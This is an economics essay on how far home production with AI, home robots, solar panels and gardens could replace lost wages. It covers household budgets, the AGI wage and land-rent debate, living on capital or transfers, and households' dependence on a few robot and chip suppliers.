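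Steel is hard to make well on a small scale. In 1958 the Chinese government had millions of people make iron in backyard furnaces, and much of it was useless. Most American steel now comes from "mini-mills", which melt scrap in electric furnaces and can be smaller than mills that smelt ore in blast furnaces. But even mini-mills usually make hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year. A home furnace would lose much more heat per kilogram, and it would be hard to control the mixture of metals.

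The main obstacle to making fertiliser at home is the equipment. A vegetable bed of 20 square metres needs about 300 grams of nitrogen a year, and the electricity to make that much ammonia would cost less than a dollar. But the usual process runs at 400 to 500°C and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure, so a household-sized version would need thick steel vessels, pumps and safety equipment to make a product worth about as little as the electricity. Compost and manure are good alternatives, as are beans, whose root bacteria take nitrogen from the air.

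Chips, including those that would run a household's own AI, are the extreme case. A leading chip factory costs over $20 billion, and some of its machines cost more than $100 million each. AI may make designing a chip much cheaper, but production still needs extremely pure silicon and air with almost no dust. The six-tenths rule can't be used to estimate the price of a household chip factory, because nobody can build one that small.

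The materials that a household cannot realistically make are often the ones that industry makes most cheaply. Ordinary steel costs about a dollar a kilogram, so a family that used 100 kilograms a year in its projects would spend about $100. A household would still need some cash to buy such materials, but a modest amount would buy a lot of them.

### Making the machine

Much of the optimism about small production overlooks the difference between making a product at home and making the machine that produces it. A family with solar panels makes its own electricity, but it bought the panels from a factory that depends on refined silicon, glass and specialised equipment. The panels are cheap because that factory is huge. Governments also affect the price. On 4 December 2026 the United States began imposing a 15% tariff on imported panels and a minimum import price of about $0.38 per watt, slightly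 more than households had been paying for panels that summer.

Of the tools for home production, 3D printers come closest to being able to reproduce themselves. The RepRap, an open-source printer, can make many of its own plastic parts. Wittbrodt, Glover and colleagues (2013) found in *Life-cycle economic analysis of distributed manufacturing with open-source 3-D printers* that these include the parts most likely to wear out, so owners could extend the machine's life cheaply. They considered the RepRap already a good investment for the average American household and expected it to reach the mass market. Thirteen years later, most households still do not own a 3D printer of any kind, and RepRap owners still have to buy the motors, heater, metal rods and electronics.

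A robot that could assemble other robots would probably make robots much cheaper, but it would not make each household self-sufficient, because a household would rarely use its robot-building machines. Suppose a set of machines takes a month to build one robot, and a robot lasts five years. A family that owned the set to keep itself supplied with one robot would use it for one month in sixty. It would pay much less by sharing the machines with 59 other families, and less still by buying from a factory that also made its own motors.

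## How much of a household's budget could home production replace?

Producing solar power, vegetables and spare parts at home can save a household money, but only in proportion to what it spends on them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the average U.S. household spent $81,905 in 2025 and had an income of $110,847 before taxes. Households in the lowest fifth by income spent $37,935 and had an income of $18,125. Some of them are retired people or students who live partly on savings or loans, and some probably under-reported their income.

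### Sorting the budget

Losing a wage shrinks the budget even without extra work at home. About $9,600 of the average household's spending goes to Social Security contributions and pension saving, and most of that stops when the wage does. The remaining budget is about $72,300 a year. It excludes income tax and mortgage principal payments because neither counts as spending in the survey.

The table sorts the rest by how far home production could replace it.

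| What the money buys | Average household | Lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Services that household members, AI or a robot could perform: eating out, childcare, cleaning, home and car repairs, personal care, legal and tax help | $9,700 | $4,700 |
| Things a household could make from bought inputs: clothing, furniture and household equipment, fruit and vegetables, electricity | $7,200 | $4,300 |
| Things it must buy: other groceries, cars, petrol, heating fuel, water, phone service, travel, entertainment | $23,300 | $11,400 |
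| Claims that no home work removes: rent, mortgage interest, property tax, insurance, healthcare, tuition, support for relatives | $32,100 | $16,900 |
| Total | $72,300 | $37,300 |

The average household's yearly spending on home repairs ($1,200), car repairs ($1,000) and legal and tax help ($300) is assumed. Electricity is $1,850 a year, which buys about 860 kWh a month at 18 cents per kWh, the US government's forecast price for 2026.

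The figures for the lowest fifth are rougher. Meyers, Paulin and Thiel, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, give the change in each category between 2023 and 2024 in both dollars and per cent. Housing, for example, rose by $620, or 4.4%, which implies about $14,100 in 2023 and $14,700 in 2024. The categories estimated this way add up to about $35,100, close to the $35,046 total in the Bureau's *Consumer Expenditures* (2025). The table shows these estimates scaled up to the 2025 total, on the assumption that poorer households divide their housing, transport and grocery spending in the same proportions as the average household.

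Some categories belong to more than one group. Restaurant spending covers ingredients as well as cooking. Tuition covers teaching and a qualification, and an AI tutor could provide only the teaching. Household services include internet access, which a family using AI at home would still need.

The first group makes up 13% of the average budget, slightly more than the 11 to 12% that counted as substitutable spending among older American couples who were still working. The last group makes up 44% of the average budget and 45% of the budget of the poorest fifth of households.

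### Three cases

In the first case, household members do the work themselves with help from today's AI. They cook instead of eating out, look after their own children, and follow a chatbot's instructions for repairs and tax forms. Suppose this replaces 60% of spending in the first group. A third of the money saved goes on inputs such as groceries and spare parts, and an AI subscription costs $240 a year. Most of these savings come from the household's own labour, and people who lost their jobs could have made many of them before chatbots existed.

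The second case adds a home robot much more capable than any on sale today, so the household can replace 90% of the first group. If the robot costs $8,000, about the price of Weave's Isaac 1, lasts five years, and needs $400 a year for electricity and repairs, the total cost is $2,000 a year.

The third case adds solar panels, a garden and a share of a small workshop.

- The panels supply half of the household's electricity. The household pays cash for them at the average American price, which works out at about 10 cents per kWh. It uses all the power itself or gets full credit for any surplus.
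- The garden supplies half of its fruit and vegetables, and seeds, compost and water cost a quarter of the shop price. For the average household this takes a bed of about 30 square metres.
- In the workshop, the household makes a quarter of its clothing, furniture and equipment. Materials cost half the shop price, and a share of the workshop costs $300 a year.

| Per year | Purchases replaced | Bought inputs | Equipment and subscriptions | Cash saved | Cash still needed |
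|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average household, AI only | $5,820 | $1,940 | $240 | $3,640 | $68,660 |
| Average household, AI and robot | $8,730 | $2,910 | $2,240 | $3,580 | $68,720 |
| Average household, everything | $11,240 | $3,580 | $3,070 | $4,590 | $67,710 |
| Lowest fifth, AI only | $2,820 | $940 | $240 | $1,640 | $35,660 |
| Lowest fifth, AI and robot | $4,230 | $1,410 | $2,240 | $580 | $36,720 |
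| Lowest fifth, everything | $5,720 | $1,810 | $2,840 | $1,070 | $36,230 |

Home production cuts the average household's need for cash by 5% with AI alone and by 6% with everything combined. Poorer households do best with AI alone, which cuts their need for cash by 4%. They already buy few services, so a robot replaces little of their spending, but it costs them as much as it costs anyone else.

The robot's extra work saves the average household $1,940 a year after the cost of inputs, and the robot costs $2,000 a year, so the household roughly breaks even. At the $20,000 price of 1X's NEO, the household would be about $2,500 a year worse off than with AI alone. A household in the lowest fifth would break even only if the robot's price were about $2,700 or less.

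Different assumptions would change these figures, but the savings still wouldn't replace a wage. Suppose the equipment and subscriptions were free, and a household could replace everything in the first two groups, with inputs costing a third of the price. The average household would save about $11,300 a year and still need $61,000. Households in the lowest fifth would save $6,000 and still need $31,300.

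Average spending figures understate how much some households could save, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides total spending on each item by all households, including those that never buy it. A frail person who pays for 20 hours of home care a week at $30 an hour spends $31,200 a year. A robot that could safely do half of that work would save $15,600 a year, several times its own cost. Parents who pay for nursery could also save a lot, but a parent without a job can usually look after the child without a robot.

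The budget also treats the last group as fixed, although unpaid work can reduce it. People can use AI to compare insurance policies, contest a medical bill or appeal a property tax assessment. If this cut spending on the last group by 3%, the average household would save another $960 a year. Shopping around counts as home production under the third-person test, so the cases above omit savings that they should include.

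A household without jobs can also cut spending without producing anything at home, because it has fewer places to go. According to Meyers and colleagues, the average household has 1.9 vehicles and 1.3 earners. Buying, fuelling, insuring and maintaining those vehicles costs about $12,300 a year, so giving up one could save around $6,000, more than in any of the three cases.

### Saving time and saving cash

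The robot looks like poor value in this budget because it mostly does work that families already do for free. The average household spends $6,491 a year on groceries, and that bill is the same whether a parent or a robot cooks. Sweeping the floor and putting away the washing do not appear in the budget, so a robot can do hundreds of hours of housework without reducing what the household spends.

Those hours still have value to the people who get them back. A robot that did half of a couple's 120 hours of housework a month would save them 720 hours a year. At the Bureau of Economic Analysis's $12.71 an hour, that time would be worth about $9,200, far more than the robot's cost.

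That time earns or saves money only if someone sells it or uses it to replace a purchase. A person who can earn $20 an hour after tax needs to work only 100 of the 720 hours to pay for the robot. Under full automation, the freed hours would have no money value, as with the cooking machine.

Replacing purchases doesn't depend on the job market, but the household soon runs out of purchases worth replacing. In the first case, the average household saves $3,640 a year. If that takes ten extra hours a week, each hour saves $7, which is worthwhile for someone with no job. Once the household has replaced most of its paid services, the next free hour could only go towards something like growing wheat, which saves almost nothing.

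A household without wages still has good reasons to want a robot, such as rest, time with children and relief from heavy work, but it needs another source of income to pay for one.

### Renting or owning the home

The average household in these calculations combines renters and owners, which matters because housing is the largest cost in the budget. Households spent an average of $6,272 on rent in 2025, but about 65% of them own their homes. Owners spent an average of only $128 on rent in 2024, according to FRED's *Expenditures*, a set of data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Renter households therefore spent an average of about $17,700 on rent in 2025.

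FRED data show that owners without a mortgage spent $7,929 on their homes in 2024, including $4,187 on maintenance, insurance and similar costs. Most of the rest was probably property tax. If their costs rose by 7.3% in 2025, as costs did for owned homes in general, they paid about $8,500.

Owning a home with a mortgage is no cheaper than renting. Homeowners spent an average of $14,293 on their homes in 2024, according to FRED data, so those with a mortgage must have spent about $19,100, not counting repayment of the loan principal. Only about 28% of American households, roughly 38 million, own their homes outright, according to FRED's *Consumer Unit Characteristics*.

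The next table gives a renter and an outright owner the same budget except for housing costs. The owner has the robot, panels, garden and workshop. The renter has only AI, because the robot saves barely more than it costs, the landlord controls the roof, and most renters have little land. The renter also saves nothing on home repairs, because the landlord pays for them out of the rent.

| Per year | Renter | Outright owner |
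|---|---|---|
| Cost of the home | $17,700 | $8,500 |
| Cash needed before home production | $73,740 | $64,540 |
| Cash saved by home production | $3,160 | $4,590 |
| Cash still needed | $70,580 | $59,950 |

The outright owner needs about $10,600 a year less than the renter, and $9,200 of that is the difference in housing costs. Owning the home outright therefore saves twice as much as the robot, panels, garden, workshop and AI combined. Real outright owners are usually older than renters and spend differently in other ways, so this comparison tests how much housing costs matter and doesn't describe two typical families.

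Owning a house outright is like receiving capital income as shelter instead of cash. A family that expected to lose its wages would therefore gain more from paying off its mortgage than from buying a robot, though few families could pay it off quickly.

Households that own their homes outright still need cash for property tax and insurance, which cost several thousand dollars a year. A household that never pays its property tax can eventually lose the house.

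### What falling prices would do

The three cases hold market prices at their 2025 level, but automation would probably make many goods and services cheaper, and households would benefit without doing any extra work. If prices halved for everything in the first three groups and stayed the same in the fourth, the average household would need $52,200 a year instead of $72,300. That $20,100 saving is more than four times the saving in the most ambitious home production case. A price fall of about 11% in those three groups would save as much as that case.

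Home production would also save households less if shop prices fell. If prices in the first group and the cost of inputs both halved, the first case would save the average household $1,700 a year instead of $3,640. Savings would fall by slightly more than half because the AI subscription would still cost $240.

The fourth group would then make up over 60% of the household's budget. Automation might also lower some of these costs. Americans spent 12.3% more on vehicle insurance in 2024, and Meyers and colleagues list expensive repairs and a shortage of mechanics among the likely reasons. Robot mechanics could lower premiums by making claims cheaper to settle. Cheaper construction could lower the cost of a building, but it would not create more land in places where people want to live.

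Hong (2026), in *Americans now spend nearly half of their budgets on food and housing*, reports that food and housing together took their largest share of household budgets in 15 years. In 2025, spending on food rose 4.6% and spending on housing rose 5.8%, while consumer prices overall rose 2.6%. Some of the increase in spending may come from people buying better food or moving to better homes, rather than from higher prices.

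The average household spent $1,309 more on shelter than in 2024, which was 39% of the increase in its total spending. If shelter costs kept rising by that amount each year and everything else stayed the same, the increases would cancel the savings from the robot, panels, garden, workshop and AI in about three and a half years.

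## Could people without wages fall back on producing for themselves?

A household working alone can cut its need for cash by only about 5%. In a group, one member could grow vegetables, another could mend roofs and a third could teach the children. Some economists argue that automation could not leave people worse off, because they could always return to this kind of arrangement if firms no longer wanted their labour. Whether that is right depends mostly on who owns the land, energy and tools the group would use.

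### The case for a fall-back

If firms stopped hiring people because machines did everything more cheaply, a baker and a roofer who lost their jobs would still have their skills, and each would still need what the other makes. If neither could afford to buy from the automated firms, they could trade with each other as they did before. A reader described this arrangement of two parallel economies in a comment on an exam answer by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2013). Some of the work would be market production, since the baker would sell bread to the roofer. But AI advice and home robots would help households make more for themselves, so the group would need to trade less.

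Restrepo (2025) formalizes the argument in *We Won't be Missed*. He models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where computers can do all valuable work given enough computing power. Suppose that 1,000 people each produced $50,000 of goods a year before AGI, or $50 million in total, and now earn $20,000 each. In a competitive market, that wage equals what each of them adds to output. If they left to form a "no-AGI zone" and worked in the old way, the rest of the economy would lose $20 million of output, but the zone would produce $50 million. Someone could therefore profit by hiring them to work in the old way, and competition for their labour would raise their average pay to at least $50,000.

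The result applies to the total wage bill, so some people could earn less than before while others earned more. It holds only if the 1,000 people have the old mix of skills.

### What the argument assumes

Restrepo acknowledges that the proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A no-AGI zone would also need land, energy and buildings, and would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Suppose the 1,000 people used to pay $5 million in rent out of their $50 million. If the rent rises to $45 million, they have $5 million left, or $5,000 each. An employer would have to offer each of them only slightly more than $5,000 to keep them from leaving.

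Restrepo gives two reasons to expect a limited loss. AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and even if it did not, wages and rents together would still rise. In the example, the zone's land and labour still produce $50 million, so a group that owned its land would lose nothing. Restrepo writes in a footnote that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people collectively, but about 35% of American households rent their homes. Tenants also farm nearly 40% of American farmland, according to Rogelberg's (2026) *American billionaires are showing off their farmland for elaborate hobbies*.

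Borrowing to buy tools could also become more expensive. If robots earned their owners 30% a year, lenders would want 30% on a tractor loan too, and the yearly interest on a $10,000 tractor would rise from $500 at 5% to $3,000. But robots would probably make tractors cheaper, and the interest on a $1,000 tractor at 30% would be $300.

The group would also have to be large. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so a group one-thousandth the size of the old economy would produce one-thousandth as much of everything. Steel mills and chemical plants cannot be scaled down that way. A thousand people could grow food, build simple houses, sew, teach and nurse the sick, but they could not make antibiotics or computer chips. To buy those, they would have to sell something to an outside economy whose machines could make it cheaply.

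### Barnett's reply

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, argues that scarce land and energy could eventually leave people unable to survive on their wages. He uses a standard production function with land added:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (including AGI workers), K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land, or any other input that investment cannot increase. The exponent c is the share of income that goes to landowners. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more worker, and rent is the extra output from one more acre. If L and K both grow m times while land stays fixed:

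new wage = old wage × m^(−c)

new rent per acre = old rent × m^(1−c)

The table shows what happens when labour and capital grow a thousandfold. The land shares are illustrations.

| Land's share of income | Technology | New wage ÷ old wage | New rent ÷ old rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Unchanged | 0.71 | 708 |
| 5% | Doubles | 1.42 | 1,416 |
| 20% | Unchanged | 0.25 | 251 |
| 20% | Doubles | 0.50 | 502 |

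With a 5% land share and no technical progress, wages fall by 29%, and tenants cannot avoid the loss by going back to their old way of life. A group that used to pay 5% of its output in rent would now owe about 35 times its output for the same land. If technology doubles, wages rise by 42% instead, so tenants no longer need the old land, though they still can't afford it.

If land stays plentiful, Restrepo's proof holds and workers as a group do not lose. But if land becomes scarce enough to push wages down, rents rise far beyond what workers as a group could pay, so those without land cannot fall back on producing for themselves.

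Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These odds are his own judgement rather than a result of his model, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer people. In the short run, wages could fall because AGI workers multiply faster than the railways and factories they need, although AGI would also speed up technical progress, which raises wages. In the long run, he thinks progress must slow, because even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once it slows, competition could push pay down to the cost of running an AGI worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

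The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that this outcome needs two conditions. Machines must be close to perfect substitutes for people, and fixed resources must matter enough that doubling both labour and capital less than doubles output. Trammell doubts the second condition because only a small share of output currently pays for natural resources. Barnett replied that both conditions were fairly plausible. Today's small share is only partly reassuring, because it could grow. The production function above assumes that land's share stays constant, but if the economy could not easily do without land, that share would rise as everything else multiplied.

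Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. If capital becomes far more productive when used without labor, investors move it out of the equipment that people use and into fully automated production.

### Why comparative advantage does not settle it

A common objection to Barnett is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task for which they give up less other output than machines would. The economist Noah Smith gives an example in his Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A unit of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But using that unit for medicine wastes $1,000 if it could produce $2,000 of engineering instead, so the human doctor keeps the job.

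In this example, the doctor can charge no more than it would cost to do the same work with computing power. Replacing the doctor's $200 of work would take a fifth of a unit of computing power, which could earn $400 in engineering, so replacement is not worthwhile. If firms built so much computing capacity that a unit earned only $100 in its best use, replacing the doctor would cost $20, and no patient would pay the doctor more than that for the same appointment. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in medicine but might not earn enough to live on.

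Restrepo reaches a similar limit. In his model, pay for any skill eventually cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace it:

highest wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do the same work

Wages stay above zero because computing power has other uses. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

Smith thinks the value of computing power would keep rising as AI made society richer, so people's pay could rise too, whereas in Restrepo's model the price of computing power settles at a constant. Smith accepts that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI without also limiting them. A shortage of chips would meet that condition, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and power,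 and thinks governments would probably step in before people starved.

### Reasons paid work might survive

People would not need to fall back on producing for themselves if they could still earn a living by working. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that AI will remain an imperfect substitute for people because it is a thousand times better at some tasks and barely better at others. Even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other. Engines replaced horses because they were better at everything by a similar margin, and because horses could not learn to drive tractors. The argument weakens as robots improve, and Tabarrok says he would worry if robots with humanlike abilities replaced many workers without making society much richer.

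*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if total computing power has a limit, people may keep doing some essential physical work, because replacing everyone who does it would take more computing power than exists.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects richer customers to spend more on things whose value depends on a human maker, such as teaching, care and craft. In one experiment, people bid 44% more for a human-made artwork when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-generated one. Paid human work of this kind could continue even if machines could do every task. But Imas expects rising incomes to pay for it, so customers would still need a source of income. Imas also accepts that labour's share of income may shrink.

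### A plot that machines can use

Suppose a plot of land yields $8,000 of food a year, ignoring the cost of seeds and tools, and the operator of an automated factory or data centre offers $20,000 a year to rent it.

A family that rents out its plot for $20,000 can buy the food it would have grown there for $8,000 and have $12,000 left. They are safe even if competition for land pushes up the price of food, because if that food rose to $20,000, the family could farm the plot themselves and eat as before.

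A tenant who used to pay $2,000 in rent for a plot that produces $8,000 worth of food kept $6,000 worth. Matching the new offer would take $20,000, so a tenant with no other income loses the plot and gets none of the extra rent. If food prices rise as well, buying food becomes harder.

Bidding like this has already begun in some places, although for commercial farms. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a landlord in Texas sold 600 acres for a Google data centre, and the tenant farmer, Cheyenne Buerger, had 60 days to finish his crop and leave. Buerger still had his family's own 6,000 acres. Ma (2026) reports that a farmer turned down $15.7 million from data centre developers, or $60,000 an acre, nearly 14 times the 2025 average of about $4,350 for American farms. Farm Policy News (2026) reports that an 82-year-old landowner would not sell her 650 acres, that at least five of her neighbours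 also refused to sell, and that landowners elsewhere turned down more than $120,000 an acre. Unlike these owners, tenants have no say once the landlord accepts an offer.

Competition from data centers for farmland is so far a local problem. Three of the largest Texas projects will use at least 16,000 acres, or about one acre in 8,000 of the state's farmland. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* warns that the possibility of rezoning can raise rents before anyone builds, but average US cropland rents are rising by only 0.6% a year.

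Higher electricity prices would hurt households in the same way. If data centres bid the price up from 18 to 50 cents per kWh, the average household's yearly bill would rise from about $1,850 to about $5,100. A family with its own solar panels would avoid part of the increase and could sell spare power at a higher price.

At today's prices, producing for oneself is more affordable than Barnett's scenario suggests. American farmland is worth about $4.3 trillion, or roughly $32,000 per household. People without jobs could also live far from any employer, where land is cheap. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell notes that the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But pasture is poorly suited to vegetables, and a family there would still need a house, water, tools and medical care.

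### Living on capital income

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that people could live very well without wages or much work of their own. They expect machines to raise output at least tenfold, and think that owning even a little capital would then provide a comfortable income. They have an interest in this conclusion because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all labour.

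Living without wages takes a lot of capital at today's prices and returns, even with home production. The household that owned its home outright and used every form of home production still needed about $60,000 a year, which would take $1.2 million in savings at a 5% return. Without home production, it would need about $92,000 more. Higher returns would reduce the savings needed in both cases.

About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% owned no shares in 2022, even through a fund. People in the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation, because they do not help to make computers, robots or energy.

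Greater total wealth would not solve this by itself. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a case in which automation raises average consumption by 18%. Even then, low-skilled households with little wealth may be unprotected unless there is broad ownership or transfers. People also can't count on keeping what they own. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi points out that forecasts of people living on capital assume that people will remain its main owners and that governments will keep respecting their property.

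### Living on transfers

Barnett and colleagues expect transfers to support people who own nothing. They compare this to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if AI filled the migrants' role and US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could pay benefits averaging more than $150,000 per adult per year. These payments would cost about $40 trillion, which is more than current US GDP but about 13% of GDP after a tenfold rise. Social Security now costs about 5% of GDP.

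It is harder to say whether governments would pay transfers to people without wages. Barnett and colleagues note that public social spending in rich countries grew from single-digit shares of GDP in the early 20th century to 15–35% today. Leicht replies in *AI & Jobs* that this happened while states and employers needed workers, who could strike, and while most taxpayers could imagine needing help themselves. Leicht expects transfers to continue for some time after full automation, then erode as the people who pay for them come to see the recipients as a separate class.

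Workers might lose influence as savers too. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe a point at which income from machines is large enough to finance further automation without workers' savings. But people would still have votes, and Trammell points out that taxing robot owners would not discourage anyone from working, which removes a usual objection to high taxes. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that human labour is naturally spread fairly evenly, since each person has one brain, while a small minority owns most capital. If income came from machines instead of work, sharing it widely would therefore take deliberate policy.

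### What home production could add, and when it could replace them

Home production works best alongside another income. Suppose a couple receives a basic income of $30,000 a year and wants to live like a household in the lowest fifth, which spends about $37,300. Using AI to do more for itself would save the couple about $1,640, a little over a fifth of the $7,300 gap.

Only a few people could rely on home production instead of capital income or transfers, and mainly for food and shelter. A family that owned its home and the $8,000 plot could grow food worth more than the average grocery bill of about $6,500. It would still need cash for property tax, medicine, seeds and repairs, as homesteading families did. But if automated firms wanted its land, the family would be better off taking the $20,000 in rent. It would then live on capital income and wouldn't need to grow its own food.

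Owning a house and a plot could also serve as insurance, because a garden would go on producing food if a government cut benefits or a company cancelled its dividend. This insurance matters most in what Restrepo calls an "algorithm-binding" transition, where computing power is plentiful and each new AI capability can cause a sudden fall in some workers' pay before governments have organised any support. Families with savings, land and the habit of doing things for themselves could get by for longer without wages. Renters with no savings would be the least protected and the first to need help.

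## Would households end up dependent on a few suppliers?

A household that lost its wages and lived on home production and a basic income would still have to buy AI, machines, energy and materials. If it only asked a chatbot how to mend a tap, it would depend little on any one supplier, because several companies sell chatbots. But if one robot did its cooking, cleaning and gardening, it would depend on the robot's maker, which would depend on a few firms for chips, motors and magnets.

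### Who supplies what

The strongest AI models run in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data miss some owners. Chip production is also concentrated. Among contract chipmakers, which make chips that other firms design, the Taiwanese company TSMC had a record 72.5% of sales in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second with 5.9%.

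Robots also need chips. Most makers buy a ready-made AI computer, most often from Nvidia's Jetson range, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. 1X's NEO uses one, Oitzman reports in The Robot Report.

Chinese companies made more than 97% of the roughly 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode (2026). Two of them, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters. Barclays estimated the Chinese share at around 85% for 2025 (Fortune, 2026). However, over 70% of the robots shipped in early 2026 went to industrial and commercial users. The home market is so small that these shares are weak evidence of who will dominate it.

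China's position in magnets is more firmly established. McKinsey estimates that the motor units that move a robot's joints account for 40 to 60% of the cost of its parts. The strongest of these units need magnets made with rare earth metals. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that China made 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets in 2024, up from around 50% in 2005, and refined 91% of the rare earths that go into them. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) puts the top refiner's share at 85% in 2025 and projects a fall to 70% by 2035 if new projects open on time. Outside China, magnet factories are developing more slowly than mines.

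China has already used this position. When it restricted rare earth exports in April 2025, some carmakers elsewhere cut production or temporarily closed factories. It announced much wider controls that October and then paused them. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now lasts until 10 January. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that China also put the operator of the only American rare earth mine on its export control list in June 2026.

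The United States, meanwhile, is restricting imports. In July 2026 the country's communications regulator, the FCC (2026), put foreign-made mobile robots on its list of equipment that threatens national security. It also listed foreign-made connected inverters, which turn the output of solar panels into mains electricity. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that models the FCC had already approved can stay on sale, but new models cannot get approval and even small changes to old ones may be blocked.

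This rule should make American households less dependent on China, but it leaves them fewer robots to choose from. It could also raise prices. DigitalToday reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that using China's supply chain cuts the cost of making a humanoid by up to two-thirds, so making one without it could cost up to three times as much.

A household would notice some shortages much sooner than others.

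| What the household uses | Main suppliers | What happens if supply stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | A few American companies | The service stops at once |
| Downloaded AI model | Mostly Chinese developers | It keeps working, but gets no better |
| Chips and magnets | TSMC, Nvidia, Chinese magnet makers | Existing machines keep working, but new ones and spare parts become scarce |
| Robot software and updates | The robot's maker alone | Some functions stop, or all of them |
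| Electricity | Usually one local network | Almost everything stops within hours |
| Groceries, timber, plastic, steel | Many sellers | The household buys elsewhere |

A magnet embargo would therefore hurt families planning to buy a robot more than those that already own one. Owners face a more immediate risk from the company that made their robot.

### What lock-in costs

Lock-in means that leaving a supplier costs so much that it can raise prices or worsen terms. Suppose a family rents a robot for $499 a month and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost the family $3,000. It might have to replace tools that fit only the old robot, pay a fee for leaving, and hire a cleaner for several weeks while the new robot learned its way around the house. If the family expects to keep the new robot for 36 months:

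largest extra charge per month = switching cost ÷ months of use = $3,000 ÷ 36 ≈ $83

The first company can therefore charge about $582 a month before the family gains by leaving. That adds about $1,000 a year to the family's bill. The company could add $250 a month if the family planned only 12 months ahead, but only $50 if it planned 60 months ahead. The $3,000 switching cost is an assumption, because too few households have robots for anyone to have measured it.

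Poorer families can be locked in more tightly than this. A family that cannot come up with $3,000 cannot switch suppliers, even if switching would pay for itself within a year. The company could then raise the price until the family would rather go without a robot.

A household that buys its robot may still depend on the maker. A $20,000 robot costs $333 a month over five years, so if the maker introduced a monthly software fee, paying anything below $333 would be cheaper than switching to a $20,000 rival with no fee. A renter would be less tied to the supplier, because they could respond to a price rise by returning 1X's NEO after the six-month minimum.

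Competition for new customers can offset some of this. If each locked-in family is worth an extra $1,000 a year, a rival has good reason to offer new customers a few free months or to pay their switching costs. But families gain from such offers only if several companies are competing for them.

Robot makers could also profit from repairs. McKinsey points out that humanoids have no standard motor unit, so each leading maker designs its own. It expects spare parts and maintenance contracts to become an important source of profit. 1X makes NEO's motors, batteries and sensors itself, according to its *NEO Factory*. This makes 1X less dependent on suppliers but probably leaves NEO owners with only one place to buy a new motor.

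### When the maker closes or locks the machine

Moxie, a $799 robot companion for children, needed a constant connection to the servers of its maker, Embodied. Gizmodo's *Moxie’s $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* reports that Embodied ran out of money in December 2024 after an expected investment fell through. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) says the robots would probably stop working within days.

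In a letter to customers, *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied then offered software that would keep the robots working. Owners could run it at home in place of the company's servers, which Embodied planned to shut down by 30 January. They first had to install a final update, then set up the software themselves. The company could no longer provide support and sent people with questions to a Reddit forum. Keeping a robot working therefore depended on a family seeing the letter and having someone technically confident enough to follow it.

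Other owners lost less. According to AppleInsider, the robot vacuum maker Neato closed in 2023, but its servers ran until October 2025 because its parent company, Vorwerk, kept paying for them. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, when it still had 42% of the American robot vacuum market. Fortune (2025) noted that even if the new owner closed iRobot, a Roomba should still clean floors, though without its app. iRobot has stayed open. Demaitre (2026), in *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*, reports that iRobot's Chinese manufacturer, Picea, completed the purchase in January and promised to keep supporting customers.

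The damage depended on how much of the machine's work ran on the company's servers. A vacuum cleaner needs them for scheduling and maps, but Moxie needed them for conversation, its whole purpose. Current home robots fall between the two. NEO has its own computer, so it could in principle do some chores without 1X's servers, but owners would lose the help of remote operators.

Such failures seem likely among home robot companies, because many are selling a new product at a low price. McKinsey estimates that a typical humanoid's parts cost $30,000 to $150,000, while 1X sells NEO for $20,000. 1X may have much lower costs than most, but any company that sells below cost must eventually cut costs, raise prices or find new investors.

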